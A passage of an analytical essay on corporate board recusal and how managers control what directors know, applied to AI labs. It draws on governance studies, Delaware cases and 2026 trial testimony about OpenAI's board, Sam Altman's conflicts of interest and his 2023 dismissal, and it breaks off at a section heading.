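Shareholders at a hybrid lab also won't necessarily press for safety. Strong shareholders might stop a friendly board from overpaying the chief executive or buying a bad company, but they have much less reason to stop it from releasing a profitable model too early, at least until the model causes expensive harm. The lawsuits that directors fear most are also about money. Pressure to be careful would have to come from the body with the public mission or from regulators, and we can't judge how well that works from the studies of ordinary companies.

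### The recusals nobody has studied

Almost all of this evidence comes from decisions in which nobody is known to have stepped aside. The FDA panelists who may have influenced their colleagues could also vote. In the acquisitions Fracassi and Tate studied, the chief executive may well have been at the meeting, arguing for the deal. A bad purchase could result from his arguments or from his friends' loyalty, and the studies can't separate the two.

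An ideal study would compare similar decisions by the same directors when the chief executive took part, when he spoke and then left, and when he had no contact with the voters. If the votes changed when he stopped speaking to the directors, that would point to informal influence. If they still favored him without any contact, structural bias would be a more likely explanation. Boards rarely publish their votes and don't assign recusals at random, so researchers are unlikely to get such data.

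The studies also measure pay and market value, neither of which shows whether a board handled a dangerous product well. A lab's shares might even rise because its directors approved a reckless release. The 7% and the $354 million are therefore not estimates of how much friendship harms safety decisions. But the studies do make it hard to assume that the remaining directors are neutral just because they own no shares.

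### What a friendly board may hear

Friendship between directors and the chief executive may also have a benefit. Adams and Ferreira (2007), as summarized by Fracassi and Tate, suggest that a chief executive may be reluctant to share private information with independent directors. A friendlier board may therefore learn more and give better advice.

This could matter a great deal at an AI lab. Suppose early tests suggest that a new model can help people make a biological weapon, but the results are ambiguous. A chief executive who expects the board to halt the release at the first bad sign has a reason to wait for more tests before telling the board. But he might tell a trusted director that same evening. She may be slower to vote for a halt, but she would know there is something to discuss.

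In the companies Fracassi and Tate studied, weaker oversight seems to have outweighed any benefit from better information, at least for shareholders. The balance could be different on a safety board, depending on how directors learn about test results. They lose little by keeping their distance from the chief executive if safety staff report to them directly, but a board with no ties to the chief executive may be independent and badly informed if all its information comes through him.

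## Who controls what the voting directors know?

Managers control most of what the voting directors know. Outside directors work part-time, usually have no staff of their own and can't test a model themselves. They learn about the company from papers that managers write and meetings where managers answer questions. After a chief executive recuses himself, the remaining directors still rely on his staff's account of the facts.

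That account can favor him even if he never lies or edits anything. An employee who drafts a safety report knows who sets her pay and who wants the launch. Without being asked, she may call an ambiguous test result "broadly in line with expectations" or put it on page 26 of 30. Some selection is unavoidable, because directors can't read everything the staff produce. But to tell a fair summary from a slanted one, a director would need the facts that the summary leaves out.

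Bad news that never arrives is even harder to notice. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of containing a dangerous flaw, and the lab's tests catch such a flaw 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If every bad result reaches the board, directors who hear nothing should lower their estimate to about 2%. If managers pass on only half of the bad results, directors who hear nothing should still put the chance at about 12%. Taking away the chief executive's vote doesn't change either figure, and the board can't tell which one is right unless it knows how reliably managers report bad news.

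### When outside directors help

In *When are outside directors effective?* (2010), Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas studied American rules of the early 2000s that forced some companies to add outside directors. Because the rules forced these changes, the companies' own reasons for changing their boards were less likely to distort the results. Performance improved after outsiders joined companies they could easily learn about, but got worse where learning about the company was difficult.

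Nobody can directly observe how hard a company is for outsiders to understand, so Duchin and colleagues inferred it from stock analysts' work in a 2007 draft. They assumed a company was harder to understand if few analysts followed it, if the analysts' earnings forecasts were far off, or if the forecasts varied widely.

An AI lab is probably hard for outsiders to learn about. Before a release, few people outside the lab have used the model, the test results are private, and interpreting them takes expertise. If the finding applies to AI labs, a lab's board could make worse decisions once the insiders have left the room, even though everyone who remains is impartial. But the study measured financial performance, and a company's safety isn't necessarily hard to judge just because its earnings are hard to forecast. The study also looked at lasting changes in board membership, so it may be weak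 evidence about what happens when one director leaves for one item.

### Chief executives without a vote

Eleven Israeli companies provide a better comparison. The government owned all or about half of each one. The law barred their chief executives from serving as directors, but they still attended virtually every meeting, so they were in effect directors who were permanently recused from voting but stayed in the room.

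In *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) used companies' board minutes to study how directors behaved. The boards disagreed with the chief executive, wholly or partly, only 2.5% of the time. They asked for more information or an update on 8% of the issues they discussed, and they had only one option to consider on 99% of issues.

The working-paper version, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), describes the sample as a year of minutes from each company, covering 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. These meetings included 1,422 decisions, so a rate of 2.5% would mean about 36 disagreements.

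These chief executives nearly always got their way without a vote, but that doesn't prove they misled anyone. Their proposals may have been good, or the chief executives may have dropped the ones they expected to lose. Directors may also have raised objections in private conversations that the minutes don't record. The boards were not entirely passive either, since in 63% of meetings the directors asked for more information, took some initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal at least once.

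Giving directors only one option may matter more than the rare disagreements. If managers ask a lab's board to approve a release on June 1, the directors can say yes or no. They might have preferred to give the model to a few hundred outside testers first, but they can't easily choose that if nobody has worked out what it would involve. A chief executive who leaves the room before the vote has still limited the directors' choice if his staff prepared only one proposal.

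### What Towers Watson's board didn't hear

Delaware's courts have dealt with several chief executives who withheld information from their boards, usually about the sale of a company. One was John Haley, who ran the consulting firm Towers Watson and chaired its board. The board let him negotiate a merger with Willis, an insurance broker, and the deal closed in 2016. The directors knew he was likely to lead the combined company and earn more, but according to the stockholders who later sued, they didn't know how much more.

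Halper, Stanisci and Bieger (2020) describe the allegations in *Disclosure Regarding Director's Conflict During Merger Negotiations*. A few months after the companies agreed on terms, the investment fund ValueAct, a major Willis stockholder, showed Haley a pay proposal worth more than $140 million over three years. Haley, who had earned $24 million over the previous three years, didn't tell his board about the proposal.

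By then, Towers's stockholders were threatening to reject the merger, so Haley reopened the negotiations, this time with ValueAct's chief investment officer, who sat on Willis's board. They roughly doubled a special dividend from $337 million, but the deal still valued Towers's shares 7% below their earlier market price. Towers's board approved the new terms without knowing about the pay proposal. One director later testified that he would have wanted to know about it.

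The trial court dismissed the suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in June 2020. Sherry (2020) reports in *CEO sold out shareholders for higher post-merger comp, plaintiffs alleged* that one justice dissented because the board already knew that Haley would probably get a raise. The majority has the better argument, because directors might reasonably trust a negotiator who expects a modest raise but watch him much more closely if he stands to earn more than five times as much.

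The court also saw "nothing inherently wrong" with letting a conflicted chief executive negotiate, provided he adequately discloses the conflict and the board supervises him. A board that relies on this approach needs updates as the conflict changes. In Haley's case, the directors learned of the pay talks only after the merger closed.

### What Mindbody's board didn't hear

The facts about Mindbody, a software company, are better established because a court found them at trial. Richard Stollmeyer, its founder and chief executive, needed cash and in August 2018 started looking for a buyer for the company without his board's knowledge. *In re Mindbody, Inc., S'holder Litig*, a summary of the appeal by the law firm Potter Anderson, describes how he favored one potential buyer, the private equity firm Vista.

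Stollmeyer told the board that he had met people from Vista, but not that they had discussed a sale. This may have been worse than telling the board nothing, because the directors had no reason to ask about a meeting he had already reported. After Vista said it would pay a substantial premium over the share price, he waited ten days to tell the full board.

In late October, the board set up a committee to handle a possible sale. It adopted guidelines that required managers to get permission for certain outside contacts. Stollmeyer broke these guidelines by tipping off Vista about the timing of the sale and the price he wanted. Kramer Levin, another law firm, notes that the board didn't know he had told Vista that a formal sale process was beginning. Vista had its final market study two days before rival private equity bidders could see the company's internal records. Vista made an offer before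 those bidders were ready, and the board accepted $36.50 a share.

In December 2024, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the finding that Stollmeyer had breached his duties and owed damages of $1 a share. It reversed the finding that Vista had helped him mislead stockholders. Mindbody's board had put an independent committee in charge of the sale process and set rules for managers, as Oracle's board had done for the NetSuite purchase. The rules failed because Stollmeyer ignored them and the committee didn't find out in time.

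### What Blue Bell's board never asked

A board can also remain ignorant without anyone hiding anything from it. Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream, and in early 2015 it had an outbreak of listeria bacteria that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off over a third of its workforce, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Mondaq reports that Blue Bell then needed rescue financing that heavily diluted its existing stockholders.

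A stockholder sued the directors, alleging that increasingly serious food safety problems had come to light before the outbreak but that no record showed the board had ever discussed them. According to JD Supra's summary, the court criticized the board for having no food safety committee, no regular process for managers to report on food safety, and no schedule for discussing it. The company had nominally complied with the FDA's monitoring requirements, but this didn't show that the board itself was monitoring food safety.

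A board's failure to make any effort to stay informed about a compliance issue critical to the business supports an inference of bad faith, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). In the case it discusses, the Delaware Supreme Court revived a claim for breach of the duty of loyalty that the trial court had dismissed. Directors can breach that duty in this way without profiting.

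This gives an AI lab's directors a legal reason to ask about safety but doesn't require much of them. A committee that meets regularly and receives safety reports would probably be enough to show an effort, even if managers left the most important test result out of every report.

### What OpenAI's directors said they were told

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. He accused them of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. Former directors and staff testified about how the organisation worked, including what its board knew before it dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023.

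The clearest complaint concerned OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she had reasons to help his case. But she described something the other directors would also have known.

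Chief executives can't consult the board about every product, so they have to decide which launches are important enough to mention. At OpenAI, this discretion let management decide whether directors heard about a launch in time to ask for its safety report or object.

The evidence about internal safety approvals is weaker. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that Molo asked David Schizer about this claim. Schizer is a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits. He replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He had been asked to assume the claim was true, so his answer isn't evidence that Altman did it.

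Former director Tasha McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure was supposed to resist pressure from investors, but that it depended on the organisation's leaders keeping the board informed. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A board with such doubts can't be much reassured by hearing no bad news. In the earlier example, it wouldn't know whether the chance of a dangerous flaw was 2% or 12%.

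Helen Toner, another former director, spoke of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than any single cause. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports her account that the decision to remove him began when Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a fellow director, confided his own concerns. Sutskever confirmed writing the board a memo alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". He later signed a letter supporting Altman's return, which he said was an attempt to keep the company from being destroyed.

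Toner and McCauley had voted to fire Altman, so they had a decision to defend. The testimony of Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, is harder to dismiss on those grounds. She had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation of why they removed him. She still testified that he told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her and others, though she had a rival startup by the time of the trial.

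Altman told the jury that he disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." His denial and the directors' complaints could both be sincere. A chief executive might leave something out because he thinks it unimportant, and the board would then be as uninformed as if he had withheld it deliberately.

### Fewer people to ask

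Rosie Campbell testified that in 2024, after Altman's return, OpenAI disbanded her AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of very capable AI, and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping such systems under human control. She said OpenAI offered members of both teams the chance to look for other jobs within the company, but she left.

Campbell also worried that the directors who joined after November 2023 lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Both changes could make it harder for a board to find out about risks. Directors with less safety experience may not know what to ask, and those who do have fewer people to ask if the specialist teams are gone. Other staff may have taken over some of the teams' work, which would make the loss smaller. But Altman could have abstained from every safety vote in 2024 and still run a company that was closing its safety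 teams.

OpenAI's 2025 agreements entitle the SSC's chair to the information the company's directors receive, but this helps only to the extent that managers inform those directors.

### A director who might tell someone else

Zilis's case was about information leaving OpenAI. She had advised the organisation since 2016 and also worked for Musk. He left the board in February 2018, and she texted him to ask whether she should "stay close and friendly with OpenAI to keep info flowing". He told her to stay close and said he planned to recruit several OpenAI staff to Tesla. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) carries a CNN report that trial evidence indicated Zilis had been a conduit between Musk and OpenAI's leaders until he started a rival company in 2023.

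The text message predates Zilis's time as a director. According to news reports of the trial, she became a director in 2020, though OpenAI had already listed her as one in March 2019. She testified that she did not discuss her board work with Musk. When asked whether passing him information had been part of her job as a director, she answered "Certainly not" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*).

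Her votes are some evidence that she acted independently of Musk. She approved large deals with Microsoft in 2021 and 2023, and Musk heavily criticized the second. But a director can vote independently and still pass on information, so her votes don't settle whether she did.

The board did not initially know that Musk was the father of her twins, born in 2021. She had agreed to keep this secret, and she told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, when a news outlet was about to publish it, though Brockman remembered learning of it from the press. He testified that other directors wanted her removed, but that he and Altman voted to let her stay because they trusted her to keep the conflict under control. Brockman had been her friend for more than a decade. The board had to judge her loyalty partly on her own account of her relationship with Musk, which Brockman said she had described as platonic.

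She left the board in 2023, after Musk's competing effort became widely known. OpenAI alleged that she knew about his plans before they were public. If so, the other directors had been sharing confidential papers with someone who knew more about a future competitor than they did.

### What stepping aside would have changed

Taking away Haley's vote at Towers Watson would not have solved the main problem, because he would still have negotiated the merger while the pay proposal stayed secret. If another director had negotiated instead, Haley's hope of that pay could not have directly affected the bargaining. The board knew enough about his conflict to replace him as negotiator at the start. It might have done so later if he had disclosed the size of the offer, so a fuller recusal at that point depended on information that only Haley and people on the other side had.

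At Mindbody, a ban on all contact with buyers would have helped if it had started in August and Stollmeyer had obeyed it. The committee's guidelines came more than two months after he began looking for a buyer, and he broke them. Even with an earlier rule, someone other than Stollmeyer would have had to check whom he was talking to.

Recusal would not have helped Blue Bell. According to the complaint the court considered, the board hadn't discussed food safety at all, so directors had no discussion to recuse themselves from. They needed regular reports from the people who inspected the plants.

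If Zilis's account is right, the launch of ChatGPT was similar, because the board made no decision from which Altman could have recused himself. If Altman falsely said that GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review, anyone who relied on that statement would have been misled whether or not he later abstained. Recusal could have helped only if it had also given the job of reporting on safety to someone who didn't work for him.

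Zilis could have stayed out of votes involving Musk, but that alone wouldn't have stopped information from reaching him. She would also have had to stop receiving board papers. Musk had an interest in almost everything OpenAI did, from its recruitment to its dealings with Microsoft, so her conflict was constant and resigning was more practical than recusal.

A strict recusal rule might have made things worse in Sutskever's case. The other directors learned of his concerns about Altman because the 2019 rule allowed him to talk to them. A rule that barred employees with stakes from board discussions and private conversations with directors could have cut the outside directors off from one of the few senior people willing to tell them what Altman had not.

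## What did recusal amount to in OpenAI's deals with Altman's companies?

The most detailed public record of recusal at an AI lab concerns business deals, not safety decisions. Most of it comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit, where Sam Altman testified in May 2026 about OpenAI's dealings with companies he partly owned. He said he recused himself from OpenAI's decisions on whether to sign, but he had suggested one of the deals and helped negotiate another.

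Deals like these involve transaction conflicts, which should be the easy cases for recusal.

### What Altman owned

On May 12, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The stakes were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest was $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to build the first fusion power plant. Altman also had $633 million in Stripe, a financial software company, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-aging drugs.

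Altman still held no direct equity in OpenAI in autumn 2026. In an interview reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026), he described only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran. He now regrets not taking shares, partly because not having them makes people distrust him.

OpenAI's 2019 rule would therefore not have covered any of these holdings. Altman's lack of equity in OpenAI also made his conflict of interest worse. He owned about a third of Helion, so if OpenAI overpaid Helion by $30 million, he would gain about $10 million. He would lose almost nothing as an investor in OpenAI, whereas Musk's Tesla shares would have lost value if Tesla had overpaid for SolarCity. Altman would still be risking his job and reputation, which may matter more to him than the money.

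### Helion

Altman became Helion's chairman in 2015 and invested $375 million in it in 2021. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for it as a good deal. In 2024 Helion signed an agreement to secure future energy for OpenAI. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it.

When Molo asked what recusal had meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire. By that definition, he could recommend Helion to the board and still count as recused. It's hard to know how much his recommendation mattered, since most of the directors who heard it in 2022 had left the board before 2024.

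Altman also testified that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power. For years he did this while chairing Helion. Recusal from the Helion contract didn't cover his dealings with Helion's rivals. If he turned down another power company's offer, Helion might benefit, and nobody would think to ask whether he should have recused himself.

Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, as OpenAI and Helion explored a larger deal. Leaving ended his duties as a Helion director, but he kept his shares and so still had a financial interest in the company.

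The following month, Jin and Clark (2026) reported in *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, that Altman had recently asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion. The startup had fallen behind on its promises and was running short of cash. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) puts his proposal at roughly $500 million, at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times Helion's previous one. At that valuation, Altman's stake would have been worth more than $10 billion on paper.

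Some employees were uneasy about the proposal but avoided an internal chat channel about the investment because they worried their comments might end up in court, according to press reports cited by the House Oversight Committee. If employees wouldn't write down their doubts, the directors were less likely to learn of them, even with Altman recused.

OpenAI refused to invest in Helion but obtained rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of its electricity by 2035, according to *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), a summary of the Journal's reporting in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks. If that is right, the refusal is the best evidence here that OpenAI could turn Altman down on a matter worth billions to him.

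The purchase rights are harder to judge. They may cost OpenAI little, and Altman testified that OpenAI had never bought or received any power from Helion. But according to the newsletter, Helion used the agreement to attract other investors, which made Altman's stake more valuable. Directors who asked only whether the terms were fair to OpenAI could have approved the agreement without noticing the benefit to Altman. Altman said he knew of a second agreement with Helion, made in March 2026, but did not know its details.

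Jin and Clark also report that Altman asked SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, to join Helion's financing while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank may have thought Helion was a good investment, but it also had a reason to please OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI's board had no vote on SoftBank's investment in Helion, so Altman had nothing to recuse himself from.

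### Reddit

In February 2024, shortly before Reddit went public, Altman owned 8.7% of it and was its third-largest shareholder (Robison, 2024, *Sam Altman is set to be one of the biggest winners*). His shares were worth more than $600 million on the first day of trading. That May, OpenAI and Reddit announced a partnership that gave OpenAI access to Reddit's posts. GeekWire describes it as a $200 million data deal.

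The announcement, which OpenAI (2024) republished, disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and that the partnership "was led by OpenAI's COO and approved by its independent Board of Directors". The chief operating officer (COO) was Brad Lightcap. An OpenAI spokesperson also said that Altman had recused himself from the decision, according to UNN's *OpenAI signs agreement to train AI on Reddit data*.

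Two years later, Molo told Altman that he had an "obvious conflict" when he led the negotiations. Altman replied that the board had kept the power to approve any final terms. "I had other people in the room with me," he said. "This was a well-discussed standard corporate recusal." He said that the deal had come out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context.

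The 2024 disclosure may be accurate, since Lightcap could have led the talks while Altman helped. But most readers would have assumed that Altman stayed out of the talks.

### Which stages the recusals covered

The table places Altman's known part in each deal on the six stages of a decision.

| Stage | Helion, 2022–2024 | Reddit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Altman asked the board to explore a deal | The deal came out of mediation |
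| Preparing the evidence | He vouched for it as a good deal | The board wanted his knowledge of the background |
| Framing the options | Not public | He took part in negotiating the terms |
| Discussion | Not public | Not public |
| Decision | He says he was recused | The board approved the terms, and he says he was recused |
| Carrying out the result | He remained in charge of OpenAI's search for energy | He remained chief executive |

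Altman's definition of recusal clearly covers the decision itself. The phrase "the decision to proceed" could also include an earlier choice to open negotiations, which would make the recusal somewhat broader. Even so, the definition left him free to do much of the work before the vote, as Tesla's loose rules did for Musk in the SolarCity purchase.

The arrangement fell well short of full recusal because Altman negotiated for OpenAI with a company he partly owned. That is a much larger role than stating a view and then leaving. Altman's description of the arrangement as "standard" is fair if he meant that the law allows it, since Delaware's safe harbor can cover a deal that an interested director negotiated.

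### The case for Altman and OpenAI

Altman has a good defense of his role in the Reddit deal. OpenAI was facing a legal threat, and the board may have feared that a negotiator who knew less would get worse terms. The directors knew about his Reddit shares, since OpenAI disclosed them publicly, and by his account they chose to use him anyway. They also kept the final decision. Under the Towers Watson ruling, a board can use a negotiator with a conflict of interest if it is properly informed and supervises him.

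The quality of that supervision is still unknown. The others in the room may have been employees who reported to Altman, or the board may have sent its own lawyer. The directors may have compared Reddit's price with other offers, or they may have seen only the finished contract. Some of this is probably in the minutes, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

Altman's case on Helion is reasonable too, at least for the first agreement. OpenAI needs a lot of electricity, and a chief executive who knows of a promising supplier should tell the board. Altman had backed Helion for years before he raised it with OpenAI, so he didn't invest to profit from a deal he knew was coming. Helion's spokesperson supports his account that he recused himself.

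Altman testified that he stays out of deals between OpenAI and his other companies and lets their boards decide (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He also denied ever receiving money from the OpenAI Startup Fund. Helen Toner had accused him of hiding his ownership of the fund from the board. He said he had held the fund temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and anyone else would have faced tax problems. In a legal brief, his lawyers called Molo's cross-examination "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*.

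Altman reportedly asked OpenAI to lead Helion's funding round and suggested that it invest $500 million. This reported proposal is the hardest part to defend, because he could have told the board that Helion was looking for money and left others to decide whether OpenAI should invest, how much and at what price.

### Cerebras and Brockman

At least one conflict on the list was minor. Molo also questioned Altman about OpenAI's $10 billion computing deal with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman held a $3.2 million stake. That was less than 0.2% of the holdings shown in court. A rule requiring recusal over any financial stake would have kept the chief executive out of one of OpenAI's largest purchases, even though this stake could hardly have affected his judgment. It would be more sensible to set a threshold, as the FDA did for its expert panels.

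Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also owned Cerebras shares, including at times when OpenAI discussed buying the company, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). A buyout would normally matter more to a shareholder than a large chip order, because the buyer usually pays a premium for the shares. Brockman also testified that he had invested in Helion and in CoreWeave, another company with a major OpenAI partnership, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

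Brockman's tie to Altman's family office, which manages Altman's investments, may be more important. Altman gave him a stake in it that was worth $10 million in 2017. That year Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, warned Musk in an email that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam as a result". Asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

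Brockman had left the board before the 2024 deals, so he had no vote on them as a director, but he remained a senior executive. If OpenAI had kept Altman out of the Helion talks and put Brockman in charge, the talks would have been led by someone who owned part of Helion and part of Altman's family fund. A recusal policy therefore has to cover the person who takes over as well as the one who steps aside.

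### The inquiries and the verdict

The House Oversight Committee wrote to Altman on May 8, 2026, four days before he testified. The committee is investigating whether nonprofits' money has gone into startups in ways that inflate the startups' value, and it cited the Helion proposal. It gave OpenAI until May 22 to provide the policies and briefing it requested.

On May 12, ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), asking it to examine OpenAI's filings closely before the company sells shares to the public. They were worried about state pension funds, which they said would probably become "forced buyers" of OpenAI shares through pooled investments, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). The West Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney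 General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* accuses Altman of "a history of self-dealing", but the letter was a request to the SEC, not a finding. The SEC declined to comment.

Neither effort appears to have produced a public finding by early December 2026. The SEC may be asking OpenAI about these deals as it reviews the company's confidential filing, but the public might not know. Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026, so investors may have to wait for a prospectus that describes his dealings. A separate investigation by several states, which PBS covered in June in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, is about harm to ChatGPT's users, not conflicts of interest.

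The trial didn't settle whether the recusals were adequate either. On May 18, after about two hours, the nine jurors unanimously decided that Musk had sued too late, without ruling on the merits of his claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, as well as the claim that Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach.

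OpenAI won the case, but the court did not decide whether Altman had handled his conflicts properly. Even a ruling on the merits might have had little to do with recusal, because the main dispute was whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust and whether OpenAI's leaders had breached it.

Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He would first have to overturn the finding that he sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported that finding.

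## Why did the November 2023 decision by OpenAI's board not last?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, and agreed to take him back four days later. The four directors who voted had kept Altman and the board's chair, Greg Brockman, out of both the discussion and the vote. They had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered the staff jobs, and the directors never gave an explanation that persuaded people.

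Sam Altman and Greg Brockman did not recuse themselves, because neither knew the board was making the decision. But in practice, their exclusion was stricter than most recusals. If excluding interested directors were enough to protect a board's decision, this decision should have lasted.

### From dismissal to return

At noon on Friday, November 17, every director except Brockman joined a video call with Altman and told him that he had lost his job and his board seat, as Fried and Reiter recount in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026). Minutes later, the same directors removed Brockman from the board. They wanted him to stay on as OpenAI's president, but he quit that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

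Over the weekend, Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's executives pressed the directors to reverse their decision. On Sunday the directors refused and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch. They told staff that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team.

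On Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) puts the figure at nearly 670 of 700. Murati signed, and so did Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier.

The directors gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat, which he regained in March 2024. Of the four directors who had voted him out, only Adam D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat.

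### What each director had at stake

| Director | Role | Part in the decision | Known interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Kept out | His job, but no direct OpenAI equity |
| Greg Brockman | Chair and president | Kept out | His position, and a stake worth almost $30 billion by 2026 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Voted for removal | A stake worth about $7 billion by 2026 |
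| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Voted for removal | Quora's chatbot service, Poe, both used and competed with OpenAI's products |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | Voted for removal | No known financial stake |
| Tasha McCauley | Management scientist at RAND | Voted for removal | No known financial stake |

Sutskever testified that his OpenAI stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and $7 billion the following May, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Its value at the time of the vote is unknown because his lawyer told him not to answer that question. The $7 billion stake was about 0.8% of the company, which was then valued at $852 billion. At the price investors paid for employees' shares in February 2024, the same percentage would have been worth roughly $660 million, though his percentage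 may have been different then.

Ilya Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 that he had not been concerned about losing his equity that weekend (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He was a director at the time, so the total ban on directors holding stakes that Mathews reported appears not to have existed.

Sutskever, a director with a fortune in OpenAI shares, therefore voted for a decision that could have made them worthless. This is some evidence that shareholders don't always vote in their financial interest. But he also testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal, so he may not have realized that his shares were at risk. Once the danger was obvious, he changed sides to save the company, which would also have saved his stake.

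A strict ban on votes by directors with equity might have kept Altman in his job. It would have excluded Sutskever, leaving only three of the six directors in favor of removal. Three votes might have been enough if the bylaws required a majority of those voting, but not if they required a majority of all directors.

Toner and McCauley both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and had connections to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good with limited resources and often worry about AI. Toner had also worked for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose founder, Holden Karnofsky, left OpenAI's board in 2021 because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. Fan and Nguyen argue that these ties may have influenced the directors' decisions.

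A call that weekend between the board and Anthropic's leaders gave the worry some force. They discussed merging the two companies, with Anthropic taking over the leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, but he did not know which side had proposed it. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The directors may simply have been looking for a safe home for OpenAI's technology. Still, a director who trusts a rival's leaders is not neutral about a merger with them, and a recusal policy limited to financial stakes would not cover that.

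### What keeping Altman out achieved

Even if Altman and Brockman had both voted against removing Altman, the motion would have passed 4–2. Their exclusion mattered because it kept them from learning about the plan and lobbying against it.

Sutskever sent his 52-page memo about Altman only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, using a form of disappearing email. He feared that if Altman heard about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

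Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but he also waited until most directors were not "obviously friendly with Sam", because he thought it wasn't feasible before then. Three directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, left during 2023, cutting the board from nine members to six. In an essay posted the day after the firing, Loeber argued that it would have been less likely if even one of them had stayed or been suitably replaced. One extra vote for Altman would not have blocked the firing, since four of seven is still a majority, but two would have produced a tie. One more friendly director might also have warned Altman. This fits the structural bias argument, because Sutskever believed that a friendlier board would protect Altman whatever the evidence.

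Because the board acted in secret, nobody tested the evidence. Sutskever testified that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati, and that he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The directors also never heard Altman's reply. When staff demanded reasons, the board's case relied heavily on Murati, and by Monday she had signed the letter against the board.

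Secrecy also did not remove Altman's influence for long. He could not lobby the directors before the vote, so he negotiated with them afterward, when he had the support of the staff and Microsoft.

### Employees with shares to sell

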